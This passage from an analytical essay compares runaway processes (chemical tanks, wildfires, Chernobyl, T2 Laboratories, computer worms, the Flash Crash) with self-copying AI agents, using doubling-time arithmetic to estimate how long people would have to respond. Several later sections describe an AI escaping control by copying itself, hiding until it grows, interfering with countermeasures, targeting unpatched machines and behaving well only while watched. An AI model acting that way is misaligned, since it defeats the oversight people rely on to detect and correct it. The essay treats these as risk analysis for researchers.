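| 0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 15 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| 25 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 4.5 |

With strong cooling, the tank settles at 10 degrees above its surroundings. If something heats it to 15 degrees above, the cooling brings it back down to 10. If it is heated past 20, heat production exceeds removal and the temperature runs away. With weak cooling, production exceeds removal at every temperature, so the tank has no steady state. Losing a tenth of the cooling is enough to move the tank from the first case to the second. The limit between them is about 0.188 kilowatts per degree, where the production curve just touches the removal line.

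At about 14 degrees, the weakly cooled tank produces heat only slightly faster than it loses it, so it warms at roughly an eighth of its initial rate. An operator watching the thermometer could reasonably conclude that the temperature was levelling off, shortly before the warming accelerates.

The risk of runaway also rises with the size of the vessel. A vessel with every dimension doubled holds eight times as much material but has only four times the wall area to lose heat through, so a mixture that is stable in the laboratory may run away in a factory.

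Once cooling is negligible, the temperature rises faster than exponentially, because each further 10 degrees takes half as long as the previous 10. If one such step takes an hour, all the later ones together would take only another hour, though in practice the ingredients run out or the vessel bursts first.

### Fire lines

A wildfire spreads when burning material heats and ignites the fuel next to it. Dry grass carries fire quickly, while heavy logs burn longer and are harder to put out. Wind supplies oxygen and bends the flames towards unburned fuel. An upward slope also brings the fuel closer to the flames. An Australian rule of thumb is that a fire's speed doubles for every 10 degrees of uphill slope.

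Crews usually contain a fire by clearing a strip of ground around it, called a fire line. In the simplest model, they succeed once the length of their line equals the fire's perimeter. Suppose a fire spreads at 1 metre a minute in every direction, so its perimeter grows by 2π, or about 6.3, metres a minute. Crews who clear 10 metres a minute and arrive after an hour face a perimeter of 377 metres, and catch up after another 101 minutes. If they arrive after two hours, they need twice as long. But if the wind doubles the fire's speed, its perimeter grows by 12.6 metres a minute, and in this model they never catch up, however early they arrive.

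This somewhat underestimates the crews, because finished sections of line stop the fire from growing there. But it also ignores spotting, in which the wind carries burning embers over the line and starts new fires beyond it. Each new fire has its own perimeter and may throw embers too.

Without spotting, a fire in steady conditions does not grow exponentially, even though each burning patch may ignite several neighbours. Patches in the middle have nothing left to ignite, so the fire spreads only at its edge. The perimeter doubles between the first hour and the second, but the next doubling takes two hours and the one after that takes four. The doubling time stays constant only if k starts above 1 and each new event has as much fresh fuel within reach as the earlier ones had.

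### How much time people have

Suppose people detect a growing process at size D and can contain it up to size C. If it keeps doubling at a constant rate, the time available is

doubling time × log₂(C/D)

where log₂(C/D) is the number of doublings it takes to get from D to C. If people can contain something 100 times bigger than what they can detect, this is about 6.6 doublings. People are in time if their response time, from the first detectable sign to an effective intervention, is shorter than the result. The slow feedback that worried Wiener enters the calculation here, as part of the response time.

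| Doubling time | Time available when C/D = 100 | Growth during a one-hour response, if nothing limits it |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5 seconds | 56 seconds | more than 10¹²⁷-fold |
| 1 minute | 6.6 minutes | about 10¹⁸-fold |
| 2 minutes | 13 minutes | about a billionfold |
| 1 day | 6.6 days | 3% |

The first row is about as fast as the Slammer computer worm's early spread in 2003. Responding within an hour works well against a process that doubles daily, but is useless against one that doubles every two minutes, which would be a billion times bigger by the time people tried to contain it than when they first noticed it.

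Earlier detection adds little time when a process grows quickly. Detecting a process at a tenth of the size adds 3.3 doublings, as does being able to contain one ten times bigger. At a doubling time of 8.5 seconds, either improvement adds only 28 seconds. Halving the growth rate doubles the total time available to intervene. Suppose the engineers noticed the first copy of the overnight software tester and could track down a hundred. They would have more than six weeks if the copies doubled every week, but less than seven hours if they doubled every hour, and they might be asleep for most of that time.

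To stop growth, the intervention must also be strong enough to bring k below 1, which means preventing more than a fraction 1 − 1/k of the new events. For k = 1.5 that is a third, and for k = 10 it is nine tenths. For the Chicago pile it was less than a tenth of one percent, and Fermi found that any one of the cadmium strips was enough to shut it down. The doubling time also depends on the time between generations, so a process with a low k can still grow quickly. If every neutron had been prompt and k had still been 1.0006, the pile's power would have doubled in about a second. A process with k = 2 and a week between generations would be far harder to suppress, but people would have much longer to do it.

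### Where the model breaks down

Every runaway process eventually runs short of fuel or targets. If a worm can infect only 10,000 machines and its victims can clean up 20,000, the outbreak never exceeds their capacity, so the model's deadline for intervening never arrives. Growth usually slows well before the limit, as more sparks land on burned ground or more of the worm's attempts reach machines it has already infected.

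Some processes also change their own k. In the reactor described in *Changes in Reactor Power with time*, hotter fuel lowers k, which tends to steady the power. Losing all the coolant would raise k by about 0.010, enough for the chain reaction to grow without the delayed neutrons, so an automatic system shuts the reactor down if power rises too high or too quickly. According to a training page from the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, TRIGA research reactors have fuel designed so that operators can deliberately make them prompt critical for a brief pulse.

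The model also assumes that growth does not respond to people's efforts to stop it. A fire doesn't hide its smoke, but a planning system might conceal itself until it was ten times bigger, which would reduce C/D from 100 to 10 and halve the available time. It might also interfere with the response, or spread slowly to avoid attention, which would give people more time if they were looking for it. The formula would still hold, but anyone using it would have to estimate D, C and the doubling time for a system that might be trying to change them.

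To apply the model to AI agents that copy themselves, researchers would need to measure:

- how many new copies a running copy starts, on average, before somebody removes it;
- how long each copy takes to start another, and whether any slow step, such as paying for servers, is unavoidable;
- how many copies there would be before anyone noticed;
- how many copies people could find and shut down, and what share of new ones they could block;
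- how long an effective response would take, including at night and across several companies;
- how many accessible machines could run the model at all;
- how much each of these numbers would change if the agents anticipated the response.

To model the growth of capability, researchers first need something to count. Neutrons and copies are discrete and nearly identical, but capability has no obvious unit. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, uses the Chicago pile to illustrate self-improving AI, but concedes that each improvement has to be a new invention, so nobody should expect the smooth, calculable growth of a uranium pile. Researchers could still choose a measure, such as the length of task a system can complete, and track its doubling time. They would then have to define D and C on that scale, which is difficult without knowing the level of capability at which people could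 no longer correct a system.

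## What happened in real runaways: reactors, chemical plants, fires and computer worms

Investigators have often worked out afterwards how fast a runaway process without intelligence grew and how long people had to respond. The people responding at the time usually had much less information. At the Chernobyl nuclear plant in 1986, a computer about 50 metres from the control desk took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate a key safety figure.

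### Chernobyl, 1986

The Chernobyl reactor used graphite to slow its neutrons and water to carry away heat. The water also absorbed some neutrons. Steam absorbs fewer, so when the water boiled, k rose, the power went up, and more water boiled. According to the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), losing all the water could raise k by four to five times the amount that makes a critical reactor prompt critical. Other effects outweighed this feedback in normal operation, but not on the night of the accident.

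Staff were preparing to test whether a turbine could power the cooling pumps for a while as it coasted to a halt. The regional grid controller had asked them to wait, so the reactor had spent about eleven hours at half power. Just after midnight on 26 April, its power fell almost to nothing, for reasons that remain unclear. The staff raised it again, but only to 200 megawatts of heat, when the test called for 700. Xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, had built up in the core, and they had withdrawn nearly all the control rods to compensate. According to a later calculation, the equivalent of eight rods remained in the core, below the minimum of 15.

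The operators began the test at 01:23:04 by shutting off the turbine's steam. Four of the eight pumps slowed down with the turbine, so less water flowed through the core and more of it boiled. At 01:23:40, an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button to insert the control rods, which needed 18 seconds to go all the way in. The first alarms for rapidly rising power came on at 01:23:43, and a signal that a fuel channel had burst came at 01:23:49.

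Pressing the button probably made things worse. A length of graphite hung below each control rod to keep water out of the channel when the rod was withdrawn. When a rod was fully out, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so k briefly rose at the bottom of the core. That night almost every rod started from the top. Staff at another Soviet plant, Ignalina, had discovered the problem in 1983. The chief designer told the other plants about it and said he would fix it, but he didn't change the design.

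The IAEA thinks the rods were probably decisive, though it says no one knows for certain what started the surge. Some details remain in dispute. Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International, for example, that it was wrong to blame the high flow of coolant for making water boil at the very bottom of the core. The surge ended when it wrecked the reactor, because the scattered core could no longer sustain a chain reaction.

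In 1992 the IAEA withdrew much of its criticism of the Chernobyl operators, who are often said to have switched off the safety systems. It had at first accepted roughly that account, which Soviet experts gave in 1986. The staff had disconnected the emergency cooling system, with the chief engineer's approval, but the IAEA believes this had no effect on the accident. They had also blocked an automatic shutdown that would have followed when the turbine stopped. In 1986 the IAEA thought this shutdown would have saved the reactor. It later concluded that the shutdown might well have destroyed the reactor about half a minute sooner, because it would have inserted the same control rods.

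The IAEA still faulted the operators for changing the test on the spot and for running the reactor with so few rods in the core. But they probably did not know how few there were, because the computer that calculated the figure had become unreliable. They also thought the minimum was meant to help them keep the power evenly spread, and did not know that withdrawing rods strengthened the feedback from steam. The final surge took seconds, but for at least twenty minutes before it the staff could have recognised the danger if anyone had told them what to look for.

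### T2 Laboratories, 2007

T2 Laboratories was a company of twelve people in Jacksonville, Florida, that made a petrol additive in a single large vessel. In *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009), the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) reconstructed the company's last batch from survivors' accounts and laboratory tests. The first step, reacting molten sodium with an organic liquid, gave off heat. The operator warmed the mixture to start the reaction, turned off the heating at about 149°C, and began cooling at about 182°C. From then on, only the cooling water kept the reaction from heating itself faster and faster.

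On 19 December 2007, the cooling failed. The CSB could not determine which part had failed. Any one of several faults, such as a stuck valve or a blocked pipe, could have stopped the cooling because the system had no backup.

A second, far more violent reaction then began, because above about 199°C sodium also reacts with the solvent in the mixture. In the CSB's tests, the temperature rose by 1,300°C a minute during this reaction and the test containers burst. T2's owners probably didn't know about the second reaction. One of them, a chemist, had made about 110 batches in a one-litre laboratory reactor, but he reported that none had gone above 193°C, six degrees below the temperature at which the reaction appeared.

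The small reactor also made the process seem to need less cooling than it did. It lost heat so easily that the chemist sometimes had to warm it and never had to cool it. The production vessel held about 9,300 litres. A vessel of that size with the same shape as the small reactor would have only about a twenty-first as much wall area per litre through which to lose heat.

At 1:23 p.m., the operator noticed the cooling problem and had a colleague call the owners, who were off site. Both came back. One, a chemical engineer, went to the control room and then to the reactor. There he told an employee that he expected a fire, and he waved people away. He then returned to the control room, 50 feet from the vessel. The other owner went to look for the plant mechanic. At 1:33 the vessel burst and its contents exploded with the energy of about 1,400 pounds of TNT. The explosion killed the engineer,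 the operator and two other employees, and injured 32 people.

The staff had ten minutes, and they used much of that time to fetch the people who were supposed to understand the process. An earlier version of the operating procedures included an instruction to fully open the water supply valve and a bypass valve if cooling failed, but the version in use that day had no emergency instructions for such a failure. Opening the valves might not have helped if the pipe was blocked.

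The vessel had an automatic safeguard, a metal disk designed to burst and release the pressure at 400 pounds per square inch (psi). T2 had sized it for the gas produced in normal operation. The CSB calculated that once the second reaction began, a disk of any size set at 400 psi would probably have been useless. The same disk set at 75 psi would likely have opened during the first reaction, and the boiling liquid would have carried away enough heat to prevent the second. An automatic device could therefore probably have stopped this runaway, but only early on, when the people watching might not yet have thought the situation serious.

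### Hermits Peak and Calf Canyon, 2022

Foresters deliberately burn small areas of forest to remove fuel that could feed a large wildfire. According to the US Forest Service's *Gallinas-Las Dispensas Prescribed Fire Declared Wildfire Review* (2022), a crew in New Mexico's Santa Fe National Forest lit a test fire at 11:34 a.m. on 6 April 2022. An hour later, the burn boss, who was in charge, judged the test a success, and the crew carried on.

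The forest was much drier than the crew realised. Light snow the previous weekend had made the fuel seem moist, but after years of drought it soon dried out again. The crew also lit the test fire where there was little heavy fuel, which made the test too easy. When the main fire moved into denser fuel, whole trees caught fire and threw embers across the fire line, starting spot fires.

The first large spot fire appeared at about 2:26 p.m. and measured 10 by 20 feet. By 2:55 the crew had surrounded it, but it covered a quarter of an acre, more than fifty times its original area. During that half hour, the burn boss told dispatchers that the crew should be able to hold it. They did, and they resumed work on the planned fire. By 3:55 there were several more spot fires and the crew had stopped lighting. At 4:06 the burn boss reported about a dozen and asked for reinforcements, but they were at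 a training exercise in Taos. By 4:20 the spot fires were merging and he ordered everyone to pull back. At about 4:38, the Forest Service declared the fire, soon named Hermits Peak, a wildfire.

The crew retreated nearly two hours after the first large spot fire, but only about 25 minutes after ignition stopped. Officials had planned the burn on the assumption that crews would need to clear a little over 460 metres of fire line an hour to contain an escape. The reviewers used a standard model that counts both sides of a fire and calculated a rate of at least 970 metres an hour, even on the most favourable assumptions, so the crew had less capacity than they needed before the burn began.

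InciWeb (2022), the federal fire information site, blamed "unexpected erratic winds" that evening and reported that the forecast had been suitable for the burn. The later review found that the morning forecast allowed for humidity of 9%, below the plan's minimum of 12%. A lookout recorded 22% at 1 p.m., although her temperature readings imply 11%. By 4 p.m. her instrument read 10%, when the true figure was probably about 6%. The plan required readings every half hour once humidity came close to the limit, but the crew kept taking them hourly. The most suitable weather station was out of service because nobody had maintained it.

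One precaution seems to have added to the danger. In 2021, as their contract specified, contractors cleared vegetation along the fire line and dragged the debris about 20 metres into the area that the crew would later burn. This made the line itself less likely to catch fire. But the debris lay in thick concentrations, sometimes under trees, and that is where the fire became intense enough to throw embers over the line.

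Meanwhile, a second fire was burning unseen nearby, at Calf Canyon. Crews had burned piles of logs there in January, and according to El Defensor Chieftain, a New Mexico newspaper, they wrongly believed that the piles were out and stopped checking them. The US Forest Service reports that the fire smouldered underground through several snowstorms. It flared up in April, and the Wildland Fire Lessons Learned Center's *Gallinas Canyon Pile Prescribed Burn Declared Wildfire Review 2022* records that it merged with the Hermits Peak fire to form the largest wildfire in the state's history. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reports that the combined fire burned more than 340,000 acres and destroyed at least 160 homes and over 900 other structures.

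Crews fully contained the fire in August, after the summer rains had arrived, so it is hard to divide the credit between the crews and the rain. The Calf Canyon fire is probably the slowest runaway described here. People had about three months to find it and could have put it out easily at almost any point, but they missed it because they thought no fire was left.

### Two computer worms

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone's help. On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released one of the first to spread widely on the internet. Each infected machine searched for others it could reach. The worm checked whether a machine was already infected, but Morris made it ignore the result one time in seven, in case administrators tried to fool it. This was often enough for copies to pile up until the infected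 machines could do little else, and people noticed the worm within hours because of the slowdown.

Programmers at several universities analyzed the worm and circulated ways to block it within about a day. Some sites had disconnected from the network as a precaution, so they were slow to receive the instructions. A common estimate is that the worm reached 6,000 machines, a tenth of the internet at the time, although that figure began as a guess. People ended this outbreak themselves, which was easier because the network was small and the worm was too disruptive to overlook.

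The Slammer worm of January 2003 left people almost no time to respond. It was small enough to fit in a single message, and each infected machine sent copies to random internet addresses as fast as its connection allowed. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines initially doubled every 8.5 seconds and that the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Infections by Code Red, which hit over 359,000 machines in July 2001, took about 37 minutes to double.

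Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines. Growing from one infected machine to 75,000 takes a little over 16 doublings, so at its initial speed the worm would have reached that number in under two and a half minutes. It took longer because its own traffic slowed it down. Within about three minutes, infected machines were together sending more than 55 million messages a second, and parts of the internet had no capacity left to carry more. After that, the worm also began to run out of uninfected targets.

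*Inside the Slammer Worm*, a later paper by Moore, Paxson and colleagues, describes the human response as ineffective. Network operators blocked the worm's traffic over the following hours, which helped to clear the congestion but came much too late to prevent infections. The harm came from overloaded networks and database servers; the worm was not designed to damage the machines it reached. Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw six months earlier, and machines that had it were safe, so people could have stopped Slammer only in the months before it spread.

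### The five-second pause

An automatic device appears to have stopped one runaway, the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. That afternoon, US share prices plunged and then largely recovered within about half an hour. Regulators published their findings in September in the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* from the CFTC, which oversees US futures markets.

The trouble centred on the E-Mini, a contract whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. At 2:32 p.m., a fund manager began using a program to sell a very large number of these contracts. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the program was designed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading, whatever the price. For about nine minutes, high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought much of what it sold. Over the next three minutes they sold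 heavily themselves, which increased trading volume and so made the program sell faster. For another minute and a half, they mostly traded contracts with each other because there were too few longer-term buyers.

At 2:45:28, a safety mechanism at the exchange halted trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that selling pressure then eased, buyers returned, and the price began to recover. The fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51, as the market rose. The pause gave others time to decide that the price was too low, and that was apparently enough to stop the self-reinforcing fall even though the original seller was still active.

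One event cannot prove that the pause caused the recovery, since bargain hunters might have stepped in anyway. The pause also covered only one market. While it was in effect, a second shortage of buyers was developing in individual shares, some of which briefly traded for a cent. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), regulators approved a broader rule in June that required every US exchange to halt trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within the previous five. The fund manager's program may not have been the whole cause of the crash. A British trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to US charges over deceptive orders he had placed in the E-Mini market, some of them that day.

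### A runaway ruled out on paper

During the Second World War, physicists working on the atomic bomb considered whether an explosion could start a runaway fusion reaction in the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, whose nuclei can fuse and release energy at a high enough temperature. If fusion released energy faster than the hot gas lost it, the reaction could heat the surrounding air and keep spreading. Before they tested the first bomb in July 1945, physicists had concluded that this would not happen. Edward Teller, who had originally raised the worry, set out the calculations with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin in a secret Los Alamos report in 1946.

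They compared the energy gained from fusion with the energy lost as radiation, much as a chemical engineer compares a tank's heat production with its cooling. They lacked good measurements of how readily nitrogen nuclei react, so they used values intended to be too high. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their main conclusion that the losses always exceed the gains, whatever the temperature.

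The safety margin shrank as the air got hotter, which the report called a "disquieting feature". The ratio of energy losses to gains fell to about 1.6 at temperatures above 100 billion degrees, and a ratio below 1 would have meant ignition. But no bomb then under consideration could have heated enough air to such temperatures, and the report identified another way for the hot gas to lose energy, which it said would make a chain reaction in air impossible. The report still called further work "highly desirable" because its argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

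The largest bomb ever exploded, in 1961, released about 2,000 times as much energy as the 1945 test, and the atmosphere did not ignite. That agrees with the calculation but does not test it where the margin was narrowest, because the explosion did not create the conditions in which the ratio would have been 1.6. Confidence about those conditions still rests on theory. The physicists could answer the question from theory because they knew which process would have to sustain itself and could put an upper limit on how fast it released energy. T2's owners could not have done a similar calculation, because they did not know about the second reaction.

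### Comparing the cases

There are six runaways if we leave out the atmosphere and count the two New Mexico fires as one. The times in the table run from the first clear sign of trouble to when people could no longer prevent most of the growth or damage. They are approximate, particularly for the worms.

| Case | Time to respond | What ended the growth | What happened to the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
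| Chernobyl | Seconds at most | The reactor destroyed itself | Emergency rods at first raised k |
| T2 Laboratories | 10 minutes | The vessel burst | Pressure disk set too high; no backup cooling |
| Hermits Peak/Calf Canyon | About 2 hours at Hermits Peak | Crews and rain, after four months | Too few crews; cleared debris fed the fire |
| Morris worm | Hours | Programmers, in a day or so | Almost none existed |
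| Slammer worm | Under 3 minutes | Full networks, then a lack of targets | Many owners had not installed the fix |
| Flash Crash | 13 minutes | Automatic pause, probably | The pause worked in one market |

People ended two of the six runaways, with help from the weather in one. An automatic device probably ended another, and the other three continued until they destroyed their surroundings or ran short of room to grow. The two that people ended were also the only ones in which people had hours or more to respond. This fits the arithmetic of response times, but six cases chosen because they are well known cannot establish a rate.

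Staff misread the state of the system in all three physical disasters. The Chernobyl operators didn't know how close they were to an unstable state, T2's owners didn't know what their mixture could do, and the New Mexico crew thought the forest was wetter than it was. In each case some of the necessary information existed. Engineers at Ignalina had seen the problem with the rods, several of T2's early batches had overheated, and forecasters had warned of very dry air. The people making decisions on the day either didn't have this information or weren't persuaded by it. Misreading mattered less with the worms and the crash. Anyone looking at a network during Slammer could see that something was badly wrong, but couldn't act soon enough.

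Chernobyl is the only one of the six cases where staff deliberately switched off safeguards, and the IAEA came to think that this made little difference. More often, a safeguard was present but unsuited to the emergency, as T2's pressure disk was. At Chernobyl and in New Mexico, measures meant to improve safety contributed to the runaway. Checking beforehand that every safeguard was switched on would not have revealed the problems with the rods, the disk or the fire line.

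All these cases are a biased sample, because investigators write long reports about disasters and seldom about runaways that somebody stopped early. For planned burns, we can at least compare escapes with the total number of projects. ABC News' *Review of prescribed fires finds gaps in key areas* gives the GAO's figures for 2012 to 2021, when 43 fires escaped out of 50,000 projects, or about one in 1,200. Even escapes usually attract little attention. The day after the Hermits Peak fire began, another planned burn in New Mexico escaped about two hours after its test fire. It burned roughly 1,600 acres outside the planned area before crews stopped its advance by the next morning, and few people outside the region heard of it.

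These disasters followed earlier runaways that people stopped or survived. The crew at Hermits Peak put out several small spot fires and surrounded a large one before the rest overwhelmed them. T2's fifth batch, in 2004, also ran away, but it didn't destroy the plant. According to the CSB, the company adjusted its recipe after such surprises and carried on. It later made the batches a third larger, and the 175th batch exploded.

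## What the comparison with fire and fission can and cannot show

T2's small laboratory reactor was a poor guide to how the same chemicals would behave in a much bigger vessel. Predicting what AI agents will do from a wildfire or a nuclear reactor is a far less direct inference, because AI agents are a different kind of thing from either. Such inferences sometimes succeed, and philosophers have worked out some ways to tell which ones deserve trust.

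### How to test an argument by analogy

To argue by analogy is to infer that because two things share some features, a further feature of one (the source) probably belongs to the other (the target) too. In 1785, for example, the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that the other planets orbit the sun and turn on their axes as Earth does, and that several have moons. He thought it reasonable to suppose that they might have inhabitants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), Susan Stebbing later found the argument not implausible because Reid claimed so little, while John Stuart Mill apparently rejected it because so much else that might matter to life was unknown.

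Counting the features that goal-directed AI shares with fire and fission doesn't help much. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", applied to swans, follows the same logical rules as "has the same length as", applied to lines. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but nobody should expect lines of the same length to do so.

In 1966, Mary Hesse proposed setting out an analogy in two columns, one for the source and one for the target. We read across the columns to see where the two are alike and where they differ, and down the source's column to ask whether the shared features cause the outcome there. Hesse required such a causal link, and required that the target not lack anything essential to it. Physicists had developed the theory of heat conduction by comparing heat with a flowing fluid, but a fluid is conserved and heat turned out not to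 be. Hesse thought this difference ruled out the comparison.

Paul Bartha's later version, from 2010, makes the test depend on the conclusion. The person offering the analogy must state exactly how the source's features lead to the outcome. A critic then checks whether the target lacks anything this explanation relies on. Other differences between the source and the target don't matter, however striking they are.

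John Norton is more sceptical. He thinks that no general rule can separate good analogies from bad ones, and that whether an analogy is good depends on facts about the particular case. Galileo, for example, saw points of light on the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing sunlight, and concluded that they were mountaintops. His reasoning was good because light and shadow work the same way on the moon as on Earth, however much the two differ in other ways.

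A weak analogy can still suggest something worth testing. In 1934, the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound made the tails of mice curl into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that the compound might also relieve pain, and tests on animals and then people showed that it did. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, and called for an experiment to test whether lightning, too, was drawn to metal points.

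### Fire, as its proponents describe it

The fullest version of the fire comparison comes from an online post about how to explain AI risk to newcomers. AI corresponds to fire, intelligence to heat, opportunities to fuel, an AI's escape to a spark, and a catastrophe to a firestorm. Fire burns anything that gets hot enough, whether a log or a house. According to the post, a sufficiently capable AI would similarly use every opportunity that served its goal, all at once. A human hacker might exploit one flaw in one company's computers, while the AI would exploit every flaw it could find, everywhere.

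The post offers this comparison to replace a story in which an AI secretly builds microscopic machines and kills everyone at the same moment. The problem with that story is that listeners picture an evil scientist and start looking for human motives.

Comparing intelligence to heat works quite well. A hot fire can burn green wood that a match would not light, and a more capable system could probably use opportunities that a weaker one would miss. But foresters can weigh the fuel on an acre of land before anything burns, while nobody can list a future system's opportunities, because some depend on abilities that people haven't seen yet.

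*AI as a natural disaster*, another post written to persuade outsiders, also tries to postpone the question of motive. It argues that people who hear about "malignant" AI ask why a machine would hate them, decide that it wouldn't, and stop worrying. It asks readers instead to imagine a book that explains, without error, how to kill everyone. Most people who found the book would never follow its instructions, but if one in a hundred might, nobody sensible would leave it lying on a table. The post argues that a machine that could work out the contents for itself would be as dangerous as the book, so anyone who calls such a machine safe must prove it.

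Despite the post's title, the book is not much like a natural disaster. Unlike an earthquake, it harms nobody until somebody decides to act on it. The argument therefore does depend on motives or bad judgement, although a small chance of either is enough. The post also openly assumes that such instructions exist, that an AI could find them almost instantly, and that nobody could stop it during the search, all of which a sceptic would dispute.

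Still, these comparisons establish two modest points. Fire does great harm without malice, which refutes the claim that a machine would have to hate people to hurt them. Fire also shows that experience with small, manageable systems is not always a safe guide to large ones, because small and large fires differ in kind. One person can stamp out a campfire, but a large fire throws embers over the lines that crews have cleared. A single counterexample like fire is enough to refute a general claim, but much more evidence is needed to show that AI would in fact spread as a large fire does.

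The online post also attempts this. It says that wildfires show "self-organized criticality", which means roughly that a system drifts by itself into a state where a small event can set off a very large one. It gives brains, neural networks and the evolution of proteins as other examples, and suggests that uncontrolled AI would plausibly spread the same way. This is close to the mistake about swans and lines. Even if a neural network and a forest both fit the description, we could not infer from that how copies of the network would move between computers.

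### The comparison, feature by feature

The table uses Hesse's columns and treats fire and fission as separate sources. It mostly covers the spread of copies, because it is harder to say what would count as fuel or a new event when capability grows.

| Feature | Fire | Fission | Goal-directed AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Spreads if burning fuel ignites enough new fuel | Grows when k is above 1 | Copies multiply if k is above 1, but k has no established value |
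| Self-feeding growth | Heat ignites nearby fuel | Neutrons split more nuclei | Copies must take steps to start more copies, and the steps can fail |
| Fuel | Dry vegetation and buildings, which burn up | Suitable material in a suitable arrangement | Computers that can run the model, which remain usable |
| Speed | Depends on weather, slope and fuel | About a minute to double in the first reactor, but far faster without delayed neutrons | Unknown, and the system might choose to go slowly |
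| Reaction to countermeasures | None | None, though k can change with temperature | Might look for a way around them |
| Concealment | Can smoulder unseen, but never by design | None, and instruments can count neutrons | Might hide its activity or alter records |
| Validated theory | Useful models, though embers are hard to predict | People can calculate and measure k in advance | None |

The first two rows contain the strongest similarities, but these are true of anything that multiplies. Bartha's test requires explaining why a fire spreads and then showing that the same explanation could hold for agents. Fire spreads because burning fuel heats nearby fuel until it ignites. Agents have no equivalent process, so all that carries over is the claim that k is above 1, which only evidence about agents can support.

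The growth formulas for a chain reaction could also describe AI agents that copy themselves, even though the mechanisms differ, provided that k (here, the average number of new copies each agent makes) stays roughly constant or changes predictably. Engineers have used a similar analogy to predict the stresses in a planned structure by running water through pipes, because the same equations govern both.

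### How fire understates a planner

The embers that crossed the firebreak at Hermits Peak went wherever the wind took them. Unlike a fire, a planning system could search for gaps in the barriers meant to contain it, and a calculation shows how much this could matter.

Suppose a program can reach 100,000 computers, and each copy tries to start ten more. The owners then fix the flaw it exploits on 95% of the machines. If the copies choose their targets at random, as the Slammer worm did, each now starts half a copy on average, and the outbreak dies out after reaching about two machines, including the first. But if the copies can identify the unfixed machines and divide them up, each can still start ten more. They would occupy all 5,000 unfixed machines within four rounds, whereas the comparison with fire would predict a total of about two. The repairs still help, because they reduce the number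 of machines the program can occupy from 100,000 to 5,000.

Concealment also limits the comparison with fire. The Calf Canyon fire smouldered unnoticed for months, but it would have smouldered in the same way with a lookout beside it. An AI system that behaved well only while someone was watching could pass every inspection. More inspections would find more smouldering log piles, but they might not find more systems like this.

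The comparison with fire can also give false comfort because a wildfire eventually runs out of fuel. A burned forest can't burn again for some time, but a computer that has run one copy of an agent can run another the next day. If engineers delete a copy but leave open the route by which it arrived, the agent can return.

### How it overstates one

A fire spreads through dry grass by heating it, but an AI agent might have to find a security flaw, rent a server or persuade someone to give it access before it could spread to a new computer. Each of these steps can fail, and each may leave a trace that people can find.

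The agent also needs particular hardware. If only one in a hundred of the 5,000 unfixed machines had the chips and memory to run the model, the copies would stop at 50. A large language model would also take longer to send than Slammer, which fitted in a single message. The model's files can run to hundreds of gigabytes, and sending 500 gigabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes more than an hour. This would give people at least some time to respond, though much less if the agent could start new copies on servers where the files were already installed.

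Although a computer worm doesn't plan, it is a better comparison than a fire for questions about how an AI might spread. A worm uses the same networks an AI would, and people stop it in some of the same ways, by fixing flaws and disconnecting machines.

The two kinds of error affect different quantities, so they don't cancel out. Planning can keep k high while targets remain, but the need for special hardware limits the number of targets. Even a very clever agent may not spread far if few suitable machines are accessible, though it may spread well beyond a fire-based estimate if there are many.

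### What fission suggests about prediction

The comparison with fission can also mislead by making the danger sound calculable. Fermi's team could predict when their pile would become critical because they understood how neutrons behave in uranium and graphite, and they could check the prediction as the pile grew. AI researchers have no comparable theory of when a group of agents would start to sustain itself.

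That is no reason for alarm or comfort, because ignorance about the target weakens an analogy whether it suggests danger or safety. For instance, it is unknown whether AI has an equivalent of the reactor's delayed neutrons. Agents might also depend on a slow step, such as copying large files or paying for servers, or they might find a way to do without it. Economist John Maynard Keynes used the term "neutral analogy" for features like this, which the source has and the target may or may not have.

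### Hanson, Yudkowsky and the choice of comparison

In November 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued online about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. Their posts, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), show that they disagreed partly about which comparisons to use. Hanson had brought up Douglas Engelbart, whose team built computer tools in the 1960s partly to help them build better tools. The team demonstrated the mouse and an early form of hypertext in 1968, but lost most of its funding a few years later and broke up without gaining a dominant position. Yudkowsky was astonished that anyone would compare this with a self-improving AI.

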